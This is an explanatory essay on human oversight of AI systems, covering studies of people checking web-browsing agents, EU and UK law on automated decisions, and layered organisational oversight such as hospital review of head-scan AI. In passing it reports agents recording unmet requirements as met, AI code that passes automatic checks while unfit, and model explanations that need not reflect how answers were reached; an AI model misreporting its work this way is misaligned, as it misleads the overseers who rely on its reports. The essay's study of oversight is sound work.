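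A more promising approach is for the agent to ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample of actions by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so a person who approved just those would see about one request for every 125 actions. That estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and an irreversible action misclassified as reversible would go through without review. Developers seem to want something close to this approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Whether people catch more mistakes when they see fewer requests remains untested. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end, but that preference doesn't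 show that they would catch more mistakes.

### Interfaces that point to errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to help people find mistakes made by a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the existing interface, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended in a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the children's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

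The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the difference. But participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without showing how well the agent carried out each step.

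The third study compared the old interface with a full new one that included the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the old, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting right ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

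With 12 people, all these estimates are uncertain. If the pattern holds, the remedy is ironic, because an overseer who is wrong just as often but more confident is less likely to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the added confidence came from the green tick marks beside the requirements, which appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

Showing people the change an agent has made may work better than describing it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had altered were less likely to let through four risky types of action, including destructive commands. Careful developers may be more likely both to inspect the lines and to stop risky actions, so an experiment is needed to test whether inspection itself makes the difference.

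### Friction, rotation and practice

Requiring people to answer before they see an AI's advice is a form of deliberate friction. It has had mixed results, in experiments that tested single judgements such as a diagnosis. A developer supervising an agent rarely has her own view of each command, so she has little to commit to. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking her at high-stakes moments what assumption her approval rests on. This is untested for agents, and it could work only if the question came rarely, because she would start to click through a question attached to every action.

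They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving the overseer a break or retraining if she misses them. Anthropic's experiment shows that such a test can reveal lapses, but it doesn't show that regular tests prevent them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Mitchell and colleagues add that recording missed errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records to judge staff.

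Rotation and enforced breaks address fatigue, and the old findings on vigilance suggest they should help. But Bainbridge's description of control rooms shows a drawback. If a newcomer needs fifteen to thirty minutes to understand what is going on, overseers who change every half hour would spend at least half of each shift without that understanding.

To counter loss of skill, Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Because a simulator cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted it to teach general problem-solving strategies. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people regularly do their work without AI. It is not known how much practice a developer would need to stay able to catch an agent's errors. Rotation, breaks and unaided practice have not been tested as remedies for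 people who oversee AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research to evaluate such measures.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and the psychology of work, recommends making the overseer's job more satisfying through a stimulating task, some autonomy and a meaningful role. It links these to the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, and notes that good design may encourage the right intentions but cannot guarantee them.

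The person doing the checking can make few of these changes alone. About a third of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed worked freelance or independently, and many of them will have no colleague to take over when they tire. An employee who codes without the agent one day a week will probably finish less than a colleague who uses it every day, and her manager has to decide whether that counts against her.

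## Does a legal duty to keep a human in the loop protect anyone?

A legal duty to keep a human in the loop protects people best when a company has let software decide about them with no human involved, and much less when someone looked at the case but simply accepted the software's decision. Legislators in the EU and the UK have tried to rule out such token reviews, but neither has set a standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

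### Decisions with nobody involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision. An organisation may still let software alone decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

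Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the word "solely", read literally, exempts any decision with even nominal human involvement, so an organisation can avoid the rule by paying someone to approve decisions with a click. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

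The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had turned down a customer, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the decision was the lender's. If that had been right, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, because SCHUFA made no decision and the lender used people to make its own. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

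Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer nearly always follows an outside score. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply, and an applicant trying to prove such reliance would need figures that only the lender has.

A fine in August 2026 showed that regulators can enforce the article. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million for these decisions and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to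 Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022, so the protection came too late for drivers who had lost income. The breach was also the easiest kind to prove. If Uber had employed staff to confirm each suspension in ten seconds, the authority would have had to show that those confirmations involved no real review.

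### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system and its use, and Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. It has five paragraphs:

1. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with a suitable interface.
2. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under misuse that one could reasonably foresee.
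3. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them into the system where that is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
4. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.
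5. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 adds that deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

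These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan applicant has to rely on Article 22.

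The fourth paragraph covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. It has little on self-control and sets no limit on how many files an overseer may have to clear in a morning. A strict regulator could still treat enough time as part of the "support" that deployers owe the overseer. The closest the paragraph comes to self-control is awareness of automation bias, which is weak protection. In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, recruiters and bankers passed on a model's discrimination even though the researchers had warned them about it.

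### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

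The Act also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. Organisations still need special grounds to let software alone make significant decisions using sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. They may let software alone make most other significant decisions if they provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to comment on it, human intervention on request, and a way to contest it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, described this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The Public Law Project had objected in evidence to Parliament that the bill would remove the existing right for every decision that does not use sensitive data.

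The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is much more specific than the Act. The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. She should do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record what she did.

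People who design or build the system do not count as involved, because they finish their work long before anyone decides about a particular person. This is a narrower idea of control than the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend, in which an engineer's earlier choices can keep a system under meaningful human control. The narrower idea makes sense for an individual's right, since an engineer cannot have considered that person's circumstances.

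The regulator has also examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers said the software only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical case in which the software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, the software alone has rejected the red candidates, even though a manager clicked, so only the people who succeed get a human decision.

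Under the Act, the rules on automated decisions, including their four safeguards, do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are meaningfully involved will therefore offer rejected candidates neither a proper human review nor the right to ask for one, and the candidates will probably not know enough to complain.

Ministers may also change the test, with Parliament's approval, by making regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. The Act already has a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision falls outside the rules if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The consultation on the regulator's guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming.

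Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the question in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view, and the power and time to do so. The committee's standard is demanding. Some of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment reached the right answer independently, then abandoned it when the AI disagreed.

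The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises how easily the companies that develop AI can pass liability to the often weaker organisations that deploy it. The committee called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The government had two months to answer, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

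### Green's two flaws

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They comprised 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American software that predicts reoffending or child neglect. He found three approaches:

- Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict decisions that software makes alone.
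- Fourteen emphasise that a human keeps discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use software for decisions with a high impact.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful", usually meaning that the person can disagree with the software, understands it and weighs other information too.

The first flaw he finds is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Much of his evidence comes from experiments like those described earlier, but some comes from real decisions. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white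 defendants with the same risk score. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of an algorithm's errors.

The policies also offer a poor measure of success. European and British guidance suggests that if reviewers agree with the software too often, its decisions should count as automated. But the rate of agreement alone does not show whether the reviewers were right. Green concludes that if software needs many corrections, an agency should improve it or stop using it.

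The second flaw is that, if human review does not work, a rule that permits an algorithm on condition of human review makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and then it needs to be accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion cannot ensure.

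Green's argument is strongest against rules that treat a human's presence as enough protection. It is weaker against a law that also regulates the quality of the software, as the AI Act does with separate requirements for data, accuracy and testing. Oversight is then one of several safeguards, so its value depends on how much protection it adds to the others. Green would still object that legislators and the public may demand less of the other safeguards because they believe a human is checking.

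### Who gets the blame

In January 2020 the police in Detroit arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his face. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the chief of police, who called the investigation sloppy. The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and, as Green argues, he and the companies had made the decisions that gave officers the system.

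The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, she argued, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light in the control room showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Much of the blame went to the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Writers have since applied the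 term to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Elish criticises explaining a failure only by the operator's actions. Her criticism holds even when the operator is at fault. The Detroit officers could have investigated properly, and the Air France pilots made mistakes.

A duty to keep a human in the loop can put someone in a moral crumple zone, because it guarantees that each decision has a named person who can be blamed for it. Green thinks this would be harmful even if reviewers were good at their job, since it would still draw attention away from the people who bought and built the system. Legal liability need not fall on the reviewer, however. Under the GDPR the organisation is answerable for its decisions, and in the Dutch case the fine went to Uber, not an employee. The danger is greater in internal discipline, criminal cases and the press, where people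 look for an individual to blame.

### What is the human there to do?

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think that legislators often add a human to the loop without deciding what that person should do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they distinguish nine roles the person can have, which are easiest to see in the case of the loan officer.

| Role | What the loan officer would be doing | What she would need |
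|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors, unusual cases and bias | Information the software lacks, and time to use it |
| Resilience | Taking over or halting the software when it breaks down | Recent practice and a way to stop it |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make the decision legitimate | An understanding of how the software reached its result |
| Dignitary | Treating the applicant as a person | Real attention to the applicant's situation |
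| Accountability | Answering for the decision | Authority that matches her responsibility |
| Stand-in | Showing that the bank has done something about the risk | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slowing decisions down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a job that software might have taken | A contract |
| Interface | Helping applicants deal with the system | Direct contact with applicants |

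Each role requires a different job design. An officer who should spot bias needs statistics across thousands of files, while one who should preserve an applicant's dignity needs time with a single file. Friction, which slows decisions down, is valuable if the bank might otherwise refuse people too hastily, but it conflicts with clearing the queue. If a law requires "human oversight" without naming the role, the bank doesn't know how to design the job and a regulator doesn't know how to test it. The bank can then comply in the cheapest way, usually by having someone there as a stand-in.

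Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn that pairing a person with a machine doesn't necessarily combine their strengths. It creates a new system with its own ways of failing, as when each relies on the other to notice a problem. Green similarly argues that governments want algorithms because they follow rules consistently and humans because they make exceptions. A policy that demands both consistency and exceptions without ranking them gives the reviewer no way to know when she has done well.

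By this measure, Article 14 of the AI Act is better than Article 22 of the GDPR. Its second paragraph states the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and rights. Its fourth describes abilities that suit the corrective and resilience roles. Article 22 guarantees human intervention but doesn't specify whether the human should correct the result, explain it or only listen. The British guidance describes in some detail what a reviewer must do but leaves the purpose mostly implicit.

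### Checking work that has no single right answer

Most of these laws and policies were written for software that produces a score or a match. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that oversight becomes much harder when the police use general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers of a narrow system define a right answer in advance, so they can measure how often the system is wrong and for whom. A language model may instead summarise a witness statement, sort reports of people at risk or draft an analysis. Even if every sentence of a summary is true, the summary can mislead by leaving out something important or emphasising the wrong thing.

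An officer can find omissions in a summary only by reading the original statement, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Suppose that reading a statement takes her 30 minutes and writing the summary takes another 10. If the model writes the summary and she checks it fully, she saves 10 minutes, minus the time she spends comparing the two texts and making corrections. If she only skims the summary, she saves more than half an hour, but her check offers little protection against omissions. Police forces want these tools mainly to free officers from paperwork, so they have a strong reason to let officers skim.

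People can sometimes check all of a model's work and still save time. An officer who asks a model to find the passage where a witness mentions a red car can verify the answer in seconds. The radiologists who worked faster with AI drafts of their reports had to look at the X-ray anyway, so the draft saved them writing. The trade-off between checking and saving time is worst when the model reads on someone's behalf. Automatic checks do not remove this trade-off. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 test in which AI-written code that passed its automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

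They also point out that a language model can give a fluent explanation that need not reflect how it reached its answer, so a reviewer who relies on it may feel informed when they are not. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence, and to prefer simpler tools where these will do. Pausing every use seems too broad if some uses can be checked quickly. Forces could time officers as they check past cases and count the omissions they miss, which would show where checking is practical.

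### What review can offer besides accuracy

Someone can accept most of the evidence on errors and still think the law should require human review, and one reason is dignity. An applicant may reasonably want another person to consider her situation before a bank or benefits office turns her away, even if the result is the same. Green agrees that decisions involving ethics and context call for human judgement, and he cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. But a reviewer who does not read the file has not considered the applicant's situation, and if she believes that someone did, she has also been deceived.

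Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, is a better reason. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes afterwards at the affected person's request. A reviewer who steps in afterwards sees fewer cases, knows what the complaint is, and can receive evidence that the software never had. For example, a loan applicant mistaken for a bankrupt person with the same name knows that the bank's record is wrong, while the loan officer has no reason to suspect it. Review on request may therefore improve accuracy as well as fairness.

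The regulator also wants organisations to monitor these reviews, because frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system. One person's complaint can therefore help people who did not complain. An organisation must act on a request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

Green doubts that a right to have a decision reviewed afterwards protects many people, because they must know the right exists and have the means to use it. The harm may also be done before they get an answer, since a driver who loses her income today cannot easily wait three months. Crick adds that people may not even know that AI influenced a decision about them, and he wants notice, reasons, challenge and redress built into the system from the start. These objections support making the right easier to use, with clear notice and a fast reply, and suspending some decisions until the review is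 complete, but they do not show that review before the decision would work better.

Review can also make someone accountable. If the officer must record what she considered and why she refused, the applicant, a court or her manager can question her reasons. This works only if she had enough time and authority to decide for herself; otherwise, the record is mainly evidence against her.

The AI Act also offers a reply to Elish, because Article 14 places duties first on the provider, not the overseer. If the screen hides information an officer needs, or she has no way to stop the system, the company that built it has broken the law. The deployer is in breach if it gives the job to someone who lacks training or authority. These duties reach the people who shaped the situation, whom a moral crumple zone shields from responsibility. They also go further than the British rules on automated decisions,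 which bind the organisation making the decision.

Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight, but it does not expressly require anyone to test whether real overseers with a real workload catch the system's errors. Even if a provider supplies a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and a bank appoints a trained officer, she might still miss most of the mistakes. Much will depend on whether regulators read "effectively overseen" in the article's first paragraph as a result that providers must demonstrate or as a list of features.

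### Evidence and approval before use

Green's alternative would make that demonstration compulsory for government agencies. He calls it institutional oversight, and it has two stages.

First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in important decisions must justify this in writing, showing that the algorithm suits the decision, is trustworthy and does not violate fundamental rights. If the algorithm fails any of these tests, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must also provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves the decisions people make. Second, the agency must publish the justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

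A benefits office, for example, could test its caseworkers on past claims with known answers and some planted errors. It would measure how many errors they corrected, how many right answers they overturned, and whether they did better than colleagues without the software. Green would require the office to prove beforehand that its caseworkers are an effective safeguard, whereas most current policies let it assume this until somebody shows otherwise.

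He thinks research may improve human oversight, and suggests studying tools that inform people without recommending a decision. But he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, partly because, as Bainbridge argued, people are asked to check a system that was chosen for outperforming them.

The proposal has drawbacks. A test covers one version of the software and one group of caseworkers, so an update or a heavier workload could make the evidence out of date, and the office would have to decide when to repeat the test. A long approval process could also delay software that performs better than the officials it would assist, who make biased and mistaken decisions too. Requiring a comparison with unaided staff would at least show when a delay is keeping better software out of use.

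In a democratic vote, a majority may approve software whose errors harm a minority, such as people accused of benefit fraud, so the ban on violating fundamental rights has to hold whatever the vote. The proposal is designed for public agencies. A bank could produce the same evidence about its loan officers, but it has no electorate, so a regulator or another outside body would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

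## What does it mean to move oversight beyond the individual?

Moving oversight beyond the individual means enabling organisations, groups of organisations and public institutions to notice what an AI system is doing and to change it, so that safety no longer depends on one person at a screen. The idea comes from sociotechnical theory, which grew out of research in British coal mines around 1950. Human-centred AI now applies it at four levels, which are the individual, the organisation, the ecosystem and society. Describing any of these levels as "in the loop" is useful only if we can say what people at that level must be able to do.

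### Two ways to mine the same coal

Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, studied what happened when mechanised "longwall" mining replaced an older method. Small groups of miners had organised their own work, and safety and output had depended on those groups. The new method broke them up. Trist and Bamforth, who worked with the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, concluded that a mine is both a technical system of machines and processes and a social system of groups, roles and habits, and that nobody should optimise one without the other, a principle known as joint optimisation.

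A later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two longwalls in the same seam with the same cutting technology but different ways of organising the work. On the conventional one, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with a single task and its own pay. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the next shift to dig out. About a third of all working time went on jobs outside the normal cycle, and most of that was extra work that one group had made for another. There was almost no work of this kind on the "composite" longwall, where 41 men shared one pay packet, rotated between tasks and decided among themselves who did what.

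The composite team produced 95% of what the researchers estimated its coal face could yield. The conventional team produced 78%, even after the researchers fully allowed for its poorer haulage. Absence was 8.2% of possible shifts on the composite longwall and 20% on the conventional one. Trist and colleagues warn that they compared only one pair of longwalls, and that the best conventional longwalls would outperform the worst composite ones. They regard the comparison as good evidence of the direction of the difference but not of its size.

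Managers had not noticed the problem and recommended the conventional longwall to the researchers as a normal, regular producer. The lowest-ranking official responsible for its whole production cycle was three ranks above the coal face, too far to control the work directly, and he blamed high costs on the miners' bargaining power. On the composite longwall, supervisors settled seven pay items instead of 170, which left them more time for safety and planning ahead.

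The study is good evidence that how work is organised can matter as much as the equipment. It is weaker evidence for adding levels of oversight, because the improvement came from giving the miners at the coal face more control over their own work.

Joint optimisation can change which technology an organisation should buy. Suppose a bank can choose between loan software that is right in 96% of cases but gives no reasons, and software that is right in 94% and shows the records it used. If loan officers reach 95% with the first and 97% with the second, the bank should buy the second, even though it is less accurate on its own. The bank could only discover this by testing the software and the officers together.

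### Xu and Gao's four levels

*The Evolution of Socio-technical Systems* (Trist, 1981) analyses three levels: the group doing the work, the whole organisation, and society. *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) adds the ecosystem, a set of organisations and AI systems that affect one another. It also renames the principle of joint optimization "human-centered joint optimization", to stress that people's needs and authority matter as well as performance.

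| Level | What people design there | An example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The division of tasks between a person and an AI system, the interface, the explanations | The screen that shows the loan officer the software's proposal |
| Organisation | Roles, workflows, training, who may decide what | How many files she receives in a morning, and who acts on the errors she reports |
| Ecosystem | How AI systems from different suppliers work together, and which has authority when they conflict | How lenders and a credit agency correct a faulty record that they all use |
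| Society | Laws and policies, and responses to effects on jobs and public trust | Which facts about a person may count against her |

Xu and Gao give each wider level a phrase modelled on "human in the loop". They take "organisation in the loop" from Thomas Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer and "society in the loop" from Iyad Rahwan, and add "ecosystem in the loop" themselves.

They give several reasons why designing each pairing of a person and an AI system well is not enough. One is that systems that work well alone may still interfere with each other, for example in a city where cars, traffic lights and delivery services all use AI. Another is that an organisation's structure and culture determine how its staff use AI, yet designers rarely treat these as part of the design. Sociotechnical designers used to fit the work around a fixed machine inside one organisation, but AI systems can change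 after release and give unexpected results, and their effects cross organisational boundaries. Some harms also become visible only on a larger scale, as when many organisations adopt decision software with the same bias.

These arguments show that work on single human-AI pairs leaves things out, but not that work at the other levels would succeed. Xu and Gao present no experiment or field trial, and their "case study" applies the framework to human-centred AI as a discipline rather than to a particular system. They also leave open whether people should design ecosystems and societies directly or only take requirements from them, and whether to start from the top or the bottom. In his more recent chapter, Xu writes that work on the ecosystem level is still in its early stages.

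### Other ways to draw the layers

Shneiderman's division of work between engineers, managers and outside bodies is also layered. As Xu summarises it, a software team works inside an organisation, the organisation belongs to an industry, and government regulation covers all three. Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations for these levels make his scheme more concrete than Xu and Gao's, but it has no separate level for organisations whose AI systems affect one another.

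In 1997 the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen published a hierarchy to explain accidents in dangerous industries. It runs from the hazardous work itself through staff, management, the company and its regulators up to government. Laws, policies and plans pass down, and reports of what is happening pass up. Rasmussen argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes everyday work towards the limits of safety. If the reports are late or incomplete, people higher up may not notice this drift until there is an accident. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, places the oversight of AI within a hierarchy of this kind.

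*Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2021) proposes three layers of control over autonomous weapons: technical, sociotechnical and governance. It also distinguishes between control before, during and after a weapon's use. For example, a mechanism for aborting an attack belongs to the technical layer during use, while a parliamentary inquiry belongs to the governance layer afterwards. The paper compares this framework with the Dutch armed forces' existing controls and finds two main gaps.

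Xu and Gao's framework is the broadest of the four and the only one with a separate level for ecosystems, but it mostly lists subjects to work on at each level. To judge whether a level has any control, it is more useful to know what information reaches it, as in Rasmussen's hierarchy, and at what point it can act, as in the weapons framework.

### When is a level in the loop?

In control engineering, a loop has definite parts. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. It needs a sensor, a setting and a switch to control the temperature, and it works badly if the heating responds too slowly.

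The same reasoning gives a test for oversight. A level is in the loop for a particular harm only if the people at that level:

- receive information about what the system is doing;
- have the authority to decide what should change;
- have the means to change the system or the way people use it;
- can act before the harm is done.

This test is an interpretation of control theory, and neither Xu and Gao nor the Dagstuhl group states it in this form. However, Gaube and colleagues also model oversight as a control loop, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need authority, skill and an action they can take in time.

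The same committee can be in the loop for one harm and out of it for another. A hospital committee that meets monthly cannot prevent today's wrong diagnosis, but it may prevent the same mistake next month. A regulator can act before anyone uses the system. If it refuses to approve a faulty device, it prevents all the harm the device would have done, although it has only test results to go on.

The conventional longwall would have failed this test. Its managers had authority over the work but did not recognise the disorganisation, so they had no reason to use that authority. The test is also narrower than Xu's use of "in the loop", which covers everyone who helps to define, train, evaluate or govern a system during its life. Under the test, someone who labelled training data three years ago is not in the loop for a mistake the system makes today.

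Passing the test does not guarantee good oversight. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer also be able to concentrate and want to reduce risk, and organisations can fail in similar ways. A supplier might know about a fault and be able to correct it, but delay because the correction would be expensive.

### Looking for bleeding in head scans

The Dagstuhl group defines human oversight as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a user who happens to notice a mistake is not carrying it out unless somebody has given her that job. The definition also allows several people or organisations to share the work.

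One of the group's examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It marks suspicious areas, estimates the probability of a bleed and can move urgent scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist then interprets the scan and signs the report. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** concerns the individual patient. The radiologist compares the AI's output with the scan and the patient's history, and can override the AI or ask a colleague for a second opinion.
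- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers meet weekly or monthly, or after an incident, to review errors, overrides and changes in the number of alerts. They can have the system retrained, limit it to certain patients or suspend it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. Compliance officers and regulators use audits, incident reports and patients' legal claims, and can order retraining or withdraw approval.

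The layers are roles, so one person can work in more than one of them. A radiologist who corrects a report and tells the safety staff about the error is using the AI, overseeing it in real time and supplying information for systemic oversight.

It is unclear when compliance oversight happens. The group's general description has compliance officers monitoring in real time, but in the head-scan example they rely on periodic audits and reports of serious incidents. The difference is large under the four-part test, because an annual audit may find a problem only after it has affected patients for a year.

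The group also filled in its template for hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can reveal gaps in a plan, but the group did not measure whether hospitals or employers that use it prevent more harm.

### Following one fault outwards

Suppose that after a software update, the AI starts to miss small bleeds on scans from one make of scanner. The radiologist is in the loop for the report, because she looks at every scan herself and can disagree with the AI, but she may not be in the loop for how long each scan waits. If the AI leaves an urgent scan near the back of the queue, she does not know it is urgent until she opens it, perhaps hours later. Somebody at the systemic level would have to prevent that harm, for example by setting a maximum waiting time for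 scans the AI has not flagged.

For errors that get past the radiologist, the number of patients harmed before the safety team corrects the fault is roughly:

patients harmed = errors per week × (weeks to notice + weeks to decide + weeks to act)

If one extra bleed a week goes unnoticed, and the team needs four weeks to see the pattern, one to decide and three to get a correction from the supplier, the total is 1 × (4 + 1 + 3) = 8 patients. If the team can suspend the AI on the day it decides, the total falls to five. If the team also spotted the fault after one week through weekly reviews, the total would fall to two. So in this invented case the hospital can protect most of these patients even if it can't repair the software, provided that its radiologists miss fewer bleeds without the AI than with the faulty version.

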